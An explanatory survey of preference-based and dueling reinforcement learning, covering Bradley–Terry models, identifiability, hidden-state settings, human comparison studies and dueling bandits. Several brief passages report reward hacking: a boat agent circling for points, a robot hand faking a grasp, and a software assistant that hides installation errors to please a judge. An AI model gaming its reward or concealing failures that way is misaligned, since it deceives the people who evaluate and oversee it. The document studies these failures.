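# Preference-Based and Dueling Reinforcement Learning: Learning from Comparisons When Reward Cannot Be Specified

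## Rewards, comparisons and hidden states: the background

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent on judgments of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and someone has to write the rule that determines the reward. Preference-based methods replace that hand-written rule with a judge, usually a person and sometimes another model, who picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. An algorithm, the learner, uses many such judgments to work out how the agent should behave. When the learner chooses both behaviours in each pair, researchers call the setting dueling. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

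Learning from comparisons matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, because it could let a system learn good behaviour when nobody can specify the reward. How well this works depends heavily on what the learner and the judge can each see. If both see everything relevant, then in theory enough comparisons determine which behaviour is best. Most of the difficulty comes from relevant things that one of them cannot see.

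### Why the reward is hard to write down

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the goal is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

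Rewarding the true goal, in this case finishing, sometimes works. But Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give two reasons why designers so often reward a stand-in instead. The true goal may be reached too rarely to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, a program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent essentially never wins, so it learns nothing from a reward for winning alone. Or the goal may be hard to describe exactly, as with keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation. A person can still recognise rudeness, or a boat going in circles, on sight. Comparison-based methods try to use that recognition without asking anyone to turn it into a formula.

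### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some *state* (for example, the positions of the boat and the targets) and the agent takes an *action* (steer left). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). An MDP also has a distribution over starting states and a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step.

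One run through the process produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. The *return* G of a trajectory is its total reward. Many authors multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, so that later rewards count for less.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Because the world and the policy can both involve chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories, so its value is defined as its average return. In an MDP whose reward depends only on the present step, some memoryless policy always achieves the highest value, although with a fixed number of steps it may also need to depend on the time step. This is not true in several of the settings with hidden information.

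In preference-based learning, the return exists but the learner never observes it. The learner instead receives one of two kinds of feedback, which Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, call cardinal and dueling. Cardinal feedback, or *numeric feedback*, is a score for a single trajectory, which can be as crude as a thumbs-up. Dueling feedback, or *comparison feedback*, is a label recording which of two trajectories the judge prefers. Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to choose between two things than to score one consistently. In theory, though, they look less informative than rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that anyone who has the rewards can reconstruct the preferences, while the reverse is less obvious.

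### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn anything about returns from choices, the learner needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. A *link function* supplies it, by turning a difference in return into a probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory. Almost everyone starts with the logistic curve:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). In its older form, each competitor has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Taking logarithms of the strengths gives the version above.

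When two trajectories have equal returns, the judge picks each with probability 0.5. When the returns differ by 1, the judge picks the better trajectory with probability 0.73, and when they differ by 3, with probability 0.95. The judge therefore makes mistakes mostly when the returns are close. Only the difference between returns affects the choice, so the judge treats returns of 100 and 101 exactly like returns of 0 and 1. Many papers also multiply the difference by a positive number β, which measures how reliably the judge picks the better option. With β = 3, a return difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.95.

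This is a substantive claim about judges, and it could be false. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.88. These correspond to return differences of 1 and 2, so under the model the difference between A and C must be 3, and the judge must prefer A to C with probability 0.95. In general, as Fang and colleagues note in their survey, n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and the model generates them all from n − 1 free numbers. For ten trajectories, that is 45 probabilities from nine numbers. No assignment of returns fits a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

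Fitting the model to such a judge still produces an answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the usual fitting procedure finds the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the judge's. Closeness is measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in the average. The fitted model is therefore a compromise that changes with the choice of pairs the judge compares.

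### What comparisons reveal when the judge sees everything

Suppose the model is right and the judge sees both trajectories in full. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited comparisons would then determine the return function, or at least the best policy.

Write x for the return difference G(A) − G(B) and p for the probability that the judge prefers A. Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 1 − p = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)). Dividing one by the other gives the odds, p/(1 − p) = e^x, and taking the logarithm gives

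log(p/(1 − p)) = G(A) − G(B).

The log-odds of the judge's choice equal the return difference, or β times the difference if the model includes β. By showing the judge the same pair repeatedly, the learner can estimate p, and therefore the difference, to any precision.

Comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory shows how far each return lies above or below the reference's return. Only the reference's return remains unknown, so comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant. A policy's value is an average of returns, so adding a constant c to every return adds c to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine the best policy. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is also undetermined, but the ranking is still the same because multiplying all values by a positive number preserves their order.

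Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a more exact form of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It describes the *ambiguity*, meaning the changes to the return or reward that would leave every comparison unchanged. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the result as a baseline for comparison with a judge who sees less.

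Comparisons determine the return up to a constant, but they leave more ambiguity in the per-step reward. For example, an agent might drive from the start to a midpoint, and from there either to the finish or into a ditch. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise. Another gives 1 for reaching the midpoint, 0 for going on to the finish, and −1 for going into the ditch. Under both, a run that finishes has return 1 and a run that ends in the ditch has return 0, so comparisons of complete runs cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

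The general version of this trick is called *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with zero for states where the run ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In a trajectory's return, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the same for every possible starting state, all returns shift by the same constant and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues show that this is the only freedom left in the reward, except that steps the agent can never reach can have any reward.

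None of this matters for finding a policy in a fixed environment. By contrast, DeepMind (2020) describes the points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a bonus meant to encourage progress, that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to zero around any closed loop, so circling earns nothing, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave the boat points on every lap.

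The unreachable steps can matter if the environment changes. Comparisons made in one environment do not constrain the learned reward at steps the agent could not reach there, and a new environment may make those steps reachable.

The baseline result also relies on the judge's mistakes. Suppose a safe route always has return 2, and a gamble has return 0 half the time and some larger return the other half. If the larger return is 3, the gamble averages 1.5 and the safe route is better, but if it is 10, the gamble averages 5 and is better. A judge who never errs would rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the learner could not tell the cases apart. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the 3 to the 2 with probability 0.73, but the 10 to the 2 with probability 0.9997, so the learner can distinguish them by how often the judge errs. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that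 noiseless comparisons reveal only an order, which may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

The baseline therefore depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, probably too heavily for comfort. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the return difference times the judge's attention to it, plus a default, which is a leaning toward one option that does not come from the return. Suppose attention is 1 and the learner observes log-odds of 1 in favour of A. A's return may be higher by 1 with no default, or lower by 1 with a default of 2 in A's favour. The paper proves that for any candidate rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the data perfectly, so collecting more of the same comparisons cannot help. The baseline is a best case because it assumes that the judge's choices depend on the return difference through a link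 function the learner knows.

### Regret and sample complexity

Identifiability concerns what a learner could determine from unlimited data, but real datasets can be much too small for that. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a judge comparing two trajectories whose returns differ by 10 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. A learner with a few hundred comparisons of that pair will probably see the better trajectory preferred every time, and cannot tell a difference of 10 from a difference of 12. Theorists use two main measures of how quickly a learner reaches a useful result.

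*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes or comparisons a learner needs to output, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a chosen ε of the best policy's. It does not measure how badly the agent behaves while learning. Wang and colleagues count episodes and comparisons separately, because a simulated episode may use almost no resources while each comparison takes a judge's time.

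*Regret* adds up, over all the episodes of learning, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner used. If the best policy is worth 10, a learner that spends 100 episodes on a policy worth 7 and then switches to the best one has a regret of 300, however long it continues. A learner that stays with a policy worth 9.9 loses only 0.1 per episode, but its regret keeps growing and exceeds 300 after 3,000 episodes. Theorists therefore look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which means that the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. Kausik and colleagues recommend regret for a system that learns while people are using it, and sample complexity for one that trains offline against a reward model. With duels, the learner uses two policies in every episode, and dueling regret averages their losses.

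### POMDPs and beliefs

In an MDP the agent knows the state, but in a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) it receives only an observation, which depends on the state and may be noisy or incomplete. The state still changes according to the same kind of probabilities.

The agent can still estimate which state it is in by keeping a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given all the observations and actions so far. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives the standard update. The agent first applies the transition probabilities to its old belief to predict how likely each state is now. It then multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability that the state would produce the new observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

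Suppose a machine is either working or broken. A working machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, and a broken one stays broken. A warning light comes on 80 percent of the time if the machine is broken and 10 percent of the time if it is working. An agent that starts certain that the machine works predicts a 0.9 chance that it still works one step later. If the light then comes on, the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for working and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for broken, so the agent's belief in "broken" is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. If the light comes on again at the next step, the same calculation gives 0.90.

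The agent sees a lit warning light in both steps, but it might sensibly carry on the first time and stop for repairs the second. A memoryless policy cannot do this because it depends only on the current light. A policy based on the belief needs nothing else from the past, because the belief summarises everything in the history that bears on the hidden state. However, computing the belief requires the probabilities in the example, and a learner usually has to estimate those too.

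### Three things that can be hidden

Papers on preference learning use the phrase "partial observability" for at least three situations. These problems have different answers, so a result about one may not help with another. The machine can serve as an example of each of them.

*The learner cannot see the state.* The agent sees only the warning light, but the judge's preferences depend on whether the machine was actually working. This is the POMDP case. The log-odds of the judge's choices still equal a difference in return, but the learner does not know which states produced it. Zolnouri and Cayci give the example of a chatbot that receives text and clicks but cannot observe the user's goals and interpretations. Their learner fits a reward to beliefs about states instead of the states themselves, so errors in its model of the world cause errors in its beliefs, which in turn cause errors in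 the reward.

*The judge has a changing inner state.* Here the agent and the judge both see inside the machine, but the judge grows irritable after a breakdown and rates everything that follows lower. Kausik and colleagues call this condition a reward-state. Their example is a reader who becomes amused or frustrated as a text goes on. The same action in the same visible state can earn different rewards depending on what came before, so the best policy may need memory even though the agent sees the environment's full state. The visible states follow Markov transitions as usual, but the judge's inner state may depend on the entire history, so this is not quite a POMDP.

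*The judge cannot see the state.* Lang and colleagues study the case where the agent sees the full state but the judge, who has a fixed reward function, must guess from partial observations what happened. In their main example, a software assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation. The log-odds of the judge's choice now equal the difference in the returns that the judge *expects*, given those observations. A learner that treats this as the difference in true returns will make errors that more comparisons do not correct. It may well learn that the easiest way to please the judge is to hide evidence of failure.

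## A simulated robot learns a backflip: the argument for comparisons and the evidence on human judgment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and video-game agents on people's choices between short video clips. The judges could mostly see everything that mattered, so the experiments show how comparison feedback works when little is hidden. Researchers had already been using comparisons since 2011, at first to learn policies directly and later to learn rewards, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). But the earlier systems solved small problems, often with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues got the method to work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and on robots with many joints.

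### The training loop

An agent of this kind may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and no judge can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what the judge would prefer, and let the agent practise against its predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
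2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to the judge in pairs. The judge picks the better clip or calls them equal. If the judge cannot compare them, the system drops the pair.
3. The reward model updates to fit all the judgments collected so far.

The fitting step applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total predicted reward of each clip and adjusts the network to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy questions, Christiano and colleagues modified the model to assume that the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time. Under this assumption, even the most obvious pair gets a wrong answer in one case out of 20.

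To decide which pairs to show, the system trains several reward models on different samples of the judgments and picks pairs on which their predictions disagree. This is a crude rule, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

Collecting human judgments throughout training turned out to be important. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

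### Backflips, robots and Atari games

For most tasks, the judges were contractors who read a description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also tested a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On the Ant task, which uses a walking robot, human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because the judges were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The human results are limited evidence because each comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers did the judging on two of the eight tasks.

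The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Agents improved a lot in most of the seven games. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score, because judges gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could pass any. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing to watch.

The backflip was a different kind of test because the simulated robot, called Hopper, came with no reward for it. The researchers judged about 900 pairs in less than an hour, and the agent learned to flip, land upright and flip again. It accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a formula that combines backward rotation with height and other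 movement, but it produced a less elegant flip than the comparisons did.

### Comparisons since 2017

Language-model developers adopted the same basic method. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe these binary choices as the typical data for aligning language models and note that a dataset usually contains only one judgment of each pair. One judgment is not enough to estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other, so the reward model has to infer it from judgments of other pairs.

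Robotics researchers still use the original loop. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons between pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm. They try to reduce the number of comparisons needed by having the agent seek out behaviour that its models are uncertain about. A program compares the clips using the true reward, which makes progress easy to measure but cannot show whether people are good at comparing.

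Whether people are good at comparing behaviours matters because the case for comparisons consists mostly of claims about people. The claims are that people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, that judges who compare don't have to agree on a scale, and that people compare more consistently than they score.

### Recognising good behaviour

The backflip is good evidence that recognising a behaviour can be easier than specifying it, but it is only one example, and the judges were experts who knew exactly what they wanted. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task with six participants who had never used the simulator, and the best of the resulting policies could do the flip.

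The participants taught the backflip twice, once by comparing clips and once by rating single clips as good or bad. Both methods worked, and the researchers thought the best flip from ratings looked closer to what they had in mind than the best flip from comparisons. Someone who can recognise a backflip can either rate one clip or compare two, so this ability is a reason to ask people instead of writing a formula, but not a reason to prefer comparisons to scores.

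OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the judge's sense of what looks right. For example, one simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it.

### Judges with different scales

A score of 4 out of 5 from a generous judge may mean the same as a 3 from a strict one, so averaging their scores mixes up an item's quality with its judges' strictness. Asking the judges only which of two items is better removes this problem.

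In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same people and the same items. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, split into three categories of 50 with five experts each. Each expert rated every painting in the category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared 612 pairs on each quality. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

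Zhao and colleagues report that rankings from comparisons were still better than rankings from ratings when they equalised the number of judgments. Without this check, the extra data could have explained the advantage, because each expert gave 3,060 comparisons but only 250 ratings.

Because comparisons don't use a scale, they don't show whether anything is good. White and colleagues complain that a judge who sees two terrible clips has no way to say so, and that comparisons don't reveal how close a learner is to what the judge wants. This need not stop a learner from finding the best policy, but it matters to someone deciding whether a robot is good enough to use. Zhao and colleagues needed scores, so they anchored the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these anchors, the scores produced by two different methods of converting comparisons differed by 0.157 points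 on average, compared with 0.282 without them.

### Errors and consistency

In theory, numeric scores look more informative than comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether this holds when people give the scores. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In each, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

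| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
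| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people. The times are for whole tasks, and one comparison covers two items.

Comparing produced fewer errors every time, but the size of the advantage varied widely. People's distance estimates ordered the pairs of cities barely better than chance, while people who compared the distances directly were right 83 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by mentally scoring each one and checking which score is higher.

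Even with fewer errors per answer, comparisons could give worse estimates than scores, because a comparison carries only one bit of information and a score can carry much more. So Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people from each group and used their answers to estimate the true numbers, on the three tasks where this was possible. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 and 0.508. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 and 0.350, a negligible difference given how much the results varied between draws. Comparisons gave the more accurate ranking on all three tasks.

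Their theory explains why the answer depends on the task. Suppose that people make n judgments of d items, spread evenly, and that scoring adds random noise with variance σ_c² to the true value. The best achievable squared error per item is then

dσ_c²/n.

For comparisons, where the noise has variance σ_o², it lies between

0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n,

where κ is at most 1/4 and gets smaller when the items differ a lot relative to the noise. Since d and n enter both formulas in the same way, collecting more data does not change which method is better. Only the noise matters. Unfortunately the two bounds are very far apart. Even with κ at 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparisons win only if their noise variance is less than 1/80 of that of scores. Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both methods on questions with known answers. That is sensible advice, but it is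 hard to follow when the reason for asking people is that nobody can write the right answer down.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs. The two kinds of feedback disagreed on nearly 60 percent of 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved ties. In 45 percent of all pairs, the answers were tied under one method but not the other. The two methods produced opposite preferences in only 14 percent.

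People also disagree with each other when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one judge's choices with the majority of three others, gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7 percent agreement. Under the same half-credit rule, agreement between their ratings and comparisons is 63.1 percent. So the mismatch between the two methods may come mostly from ordinary disagreement between people rather than from the question format.

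Judges can also make the same mistake consistently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studies language models as judges, reports that comparing two answers side by side can amplify unimportant differences in tone or style, and that the models' preferences can be circular.

### Time and effort

The people in Shah and colleagues' experiments finished faster when they compared. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for paintings, with 13.89 seconds per comparison against 25.32 per rating. That study had only five participants, and comparisons improved agreement for some and reduced it for others. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage among eight people judging captions, although they described comparing as more natural.

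White and colleagues found the opposite. Their 20 participants, including the six who taught the backflip, gave 14.03 ratings per minute but 8.7 comparisons. The participants also found comparing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, although they liked the two methods equally.

A plausible explanation for the conflict is that a comparison saves thinking but requires looking at two things. Counting every spelling mistake in a paragraph is slow, but a person can often guess which of two paragraphs has more. There was little thinking to save in White and colleagues' study, because the clips lasted one to two seconds and participants only had to call each one good or bad. Similar-looking clips slowed comparisons further, so that on a running task called Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

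Judges can also say how much better one answer is without spending much more time. Whitfill and Slocum asked judges how much they would pay for the improvement, and the judges reported taking roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than when they only picked the better answer.

### Which feedback trains better policies?

Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores without using human judgments. They replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to predict that number. On the robotics tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons. Their explanation is that rewards vary so much in size that the network has more trouble predicting them than predicting which of two clips is better. On Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. So on some tasks, comparisons can work better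 than scores for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

With people, the results slightly favor ratings instead. Each of White and colleagues' participants had 30 minutes to train an agent with each method, in random order. On the two tasks with a known reward, ratings produced policies about as good as those from comparisons, or better. At the speeds above, half an hour yields about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons, so the extra data may explain some of this result. The study had only seven people per task, and some of them trained very poor agents, perhaps because they misunderstood the task.

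*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) makes a more recent case for ratings. Its method takes one trajectory from each rating class, say one "bad", one "neutral" and one "good", and trains the reward model to put them in that order. Although the method learns from ratings, it uses only their order. In simulations it matched or beat methods based on comparisons. But the study with human participants tested it against White and colleagues' rating method, so it provides little evidence on whether people should rate or compare.

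For language models, whether ratings or comparisons work better for training depends on how people judge the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. People judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When they judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model's choices had a win rate 11.2 percentage points higher than unselected answers, and the rating-trained model's choices had one 5.3 points higher. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model. Each reward model did better than the other when the evaluation used the same kind of feedback as its training, so an evaluation that uses only comparisons may favor systems trained on comparisons.

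*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) observes that most published findings favour comparisons, but argues for using ratings as well, since they are far more abundant. White and colleagues also suggest using both, with ratings first to quickly teach the agent roughly what is good, and then comparisons to refine what it has learned. This seems reasonable, because there is fairly strong evidence that people make fewer errors when comparing, but weaker evidence that this leads to better policies.

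### What the judge is comparing

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person choosing between two clips responds to the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this is often wrong, because people also care about the states in which a clip starts and ends.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, though most would surely prefer the first.

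Knox and colleagues propose that judges respond to a clip's *regret*, meaning how much the agent lost by not acting optimally during the clip. (This is different from the learner's regret over the whole of training.) Write V*(s) for the highest total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. If chance plays no role, then

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

In the example, V*(start) is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The model applies the logistic curve to the difference in regret and predicts that the judge prefers the first clip with probability σ(4), or about 0.98.

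When chance plays a role, the general definition of regret counts the agent's bad decisions and ignores luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but if buying the ticket was a bad bet, the regret is still positive.

Knox and colleagues prove that if judges choose according to regret, then unlimited comparisons of all possible pairs of clips determine the optimal policies. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the clips at the top of the judge's ranking are exactly the optimal ones. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the set of optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces the judge's choices therefore has the same optimal policies as the true one. The argument works even if the judge never makes a mistake.

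The partial-return model has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues show three settings in which it fails.

Learning from comparisons can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. The earlier gamble was an example where outcomes depend on chance, but the problem also arises without chance if the clips are short. Suppose an agent can quit, with a penalty of 2, or finish a job in two steps. It should finish if the penalty for each step is 0.5, and quit if it is 1.5. A judge who sees only single steps prefers a working step to quitting in both cases, so the comparisons are identical.

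When a task can end early, comparing clips of equal length may not show whether the agent should finish quickly or never finish, even if the judge makes mistakes. An agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal should hurry, while one that receives +1 per step should avoid the goal forever. The two rewards differ by 2 at every step, which adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length and so doesn't change which one is preferred. Comparing complete runs of different lengths would reveal the difference, but the usual method compares clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making all episodes the same length, though they did so because the moment an episode ends can reveal what the task is.

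Finally, comparisons of single-step clips provide no information about the discount factor γ. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 2 one step later should wait if γ is above 0.5 and take the 1 if it is below. A judge who compares single steps shows only that 2 is better than 1. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language-model applications use segments of length one, since they treat a whole answer as a single step. The discount factor is irrelevant for a one-off answer but could matter over a long conversation.

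These results assume that people choose in a certain way. To find out how people do choose, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van drives across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep loses 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks add or subtract small amounts. Participants learned these rules, played the game and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

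The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model, though both left most of what people did unexplained. Average loss on held-out data, where lower is better, was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57 percent, and the partial-return model gave it about 54 percent.

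The choice of model also affected the policies. When Knox and colleagues split the data into small sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. With sets of 181 or more, both models always led to one. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the model produced policies worse than random driving.

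The regret model takes a lot of computation, because finding V* means working out the best possible behaviour under every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues had to approximate V* even on their small grid. The model also assumes that judges can tell good decisions from bad ones, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

The two models sometimes make identical predictions. If chance plays no role and both clips start in the same state and continue until the task is over, then V*(start) is the same for both and V*(end) is zero, so the difference in regret is just the difference in return. The choice between the models therefore matters mainly for short clips like those of the backflip, and much less when judges compare complete attempts at the same task.

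## Duels between trajectories: learning a good policy from wins and losses

When a judge compares complete runs, the learner still has to choose which two policies to run. Christiano and colleagues picked pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed. Their robots practised in simulation, so bad behaviour during training did no harm. Bad behaviour matters much more if each run affects a patient or a customer. Theorists therefore study how to choose duels so that the learner finds a good policy quickly and runs few bad ones while learning.

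### Duels between fixed options

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues study the simplest version, with K options and no states. In each round the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. The name comes from the standard multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their main example is a search engine for a company's internal network, which has to choose among K ranking methods. It can mix the results of two methods into one list and infer from a user's clicks which method the user prefers.

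If the better of two options wins each duel with probability 1/2 + ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² duels, times a logarithmic factor, to be confident which is better. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, that is about 100 duels if the better option wins 60 percent of the time and 10,000 if it wins 51 percent.

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps one option as the current champion and duels it against each of the others in turn. It drops an option once the duels show with high confidence that the champion is better. An option that convincingly beats the champion replaces it. The more efficient of the algorithm's two versions then also drops every option that was trailing the old champion, even if the margin was too small to be conclusive. The last remaining option duels itself from then on.

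If ε is now the best option's margin over its closest rival, the expected regret over T rounds is at most of order

(K/ε) · log T.

The 1/ε arises because eliminating a close rival takes about 1/ε² duels, and each duel adds about ε to the regret, which Yue and colleagues measure in win probability. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires the judge's preferences to put the options in a fixed order from best to worst. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A's margin over C must also be at least as large as each of the other two margins, and no larger than their sum. Bradley–Terry judges satisfy these conditions, but a judge with circular preferences does not.

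### The cost of a duel

Later work mostly measures regret in return. If G* is the best policy's average return, and the two policies in a duel have average returns G₁ and G₂, then the *dueling regret* of that duel is

G* − (G₁ + G₂)/2.

Suppose there are three policies, which always earn returns of 3, 2 and 0, and a Bradley–Terry judge.

| Duel | Chance that the first policy wins | Dueling regret |
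|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Best against second | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Second against worst | 0.88 | 2 |
| Best against itself | 0.5 | 0 |

Duels between the best and worst policies give much less noisy results than duels between the best and second-best, but each one adds three times as much regret. By the 1/ε² rule, the learner needs nearly four times as many duels to separate the best policy from the second-best as from the worst, so the total regret is only a little over a quarter higher.

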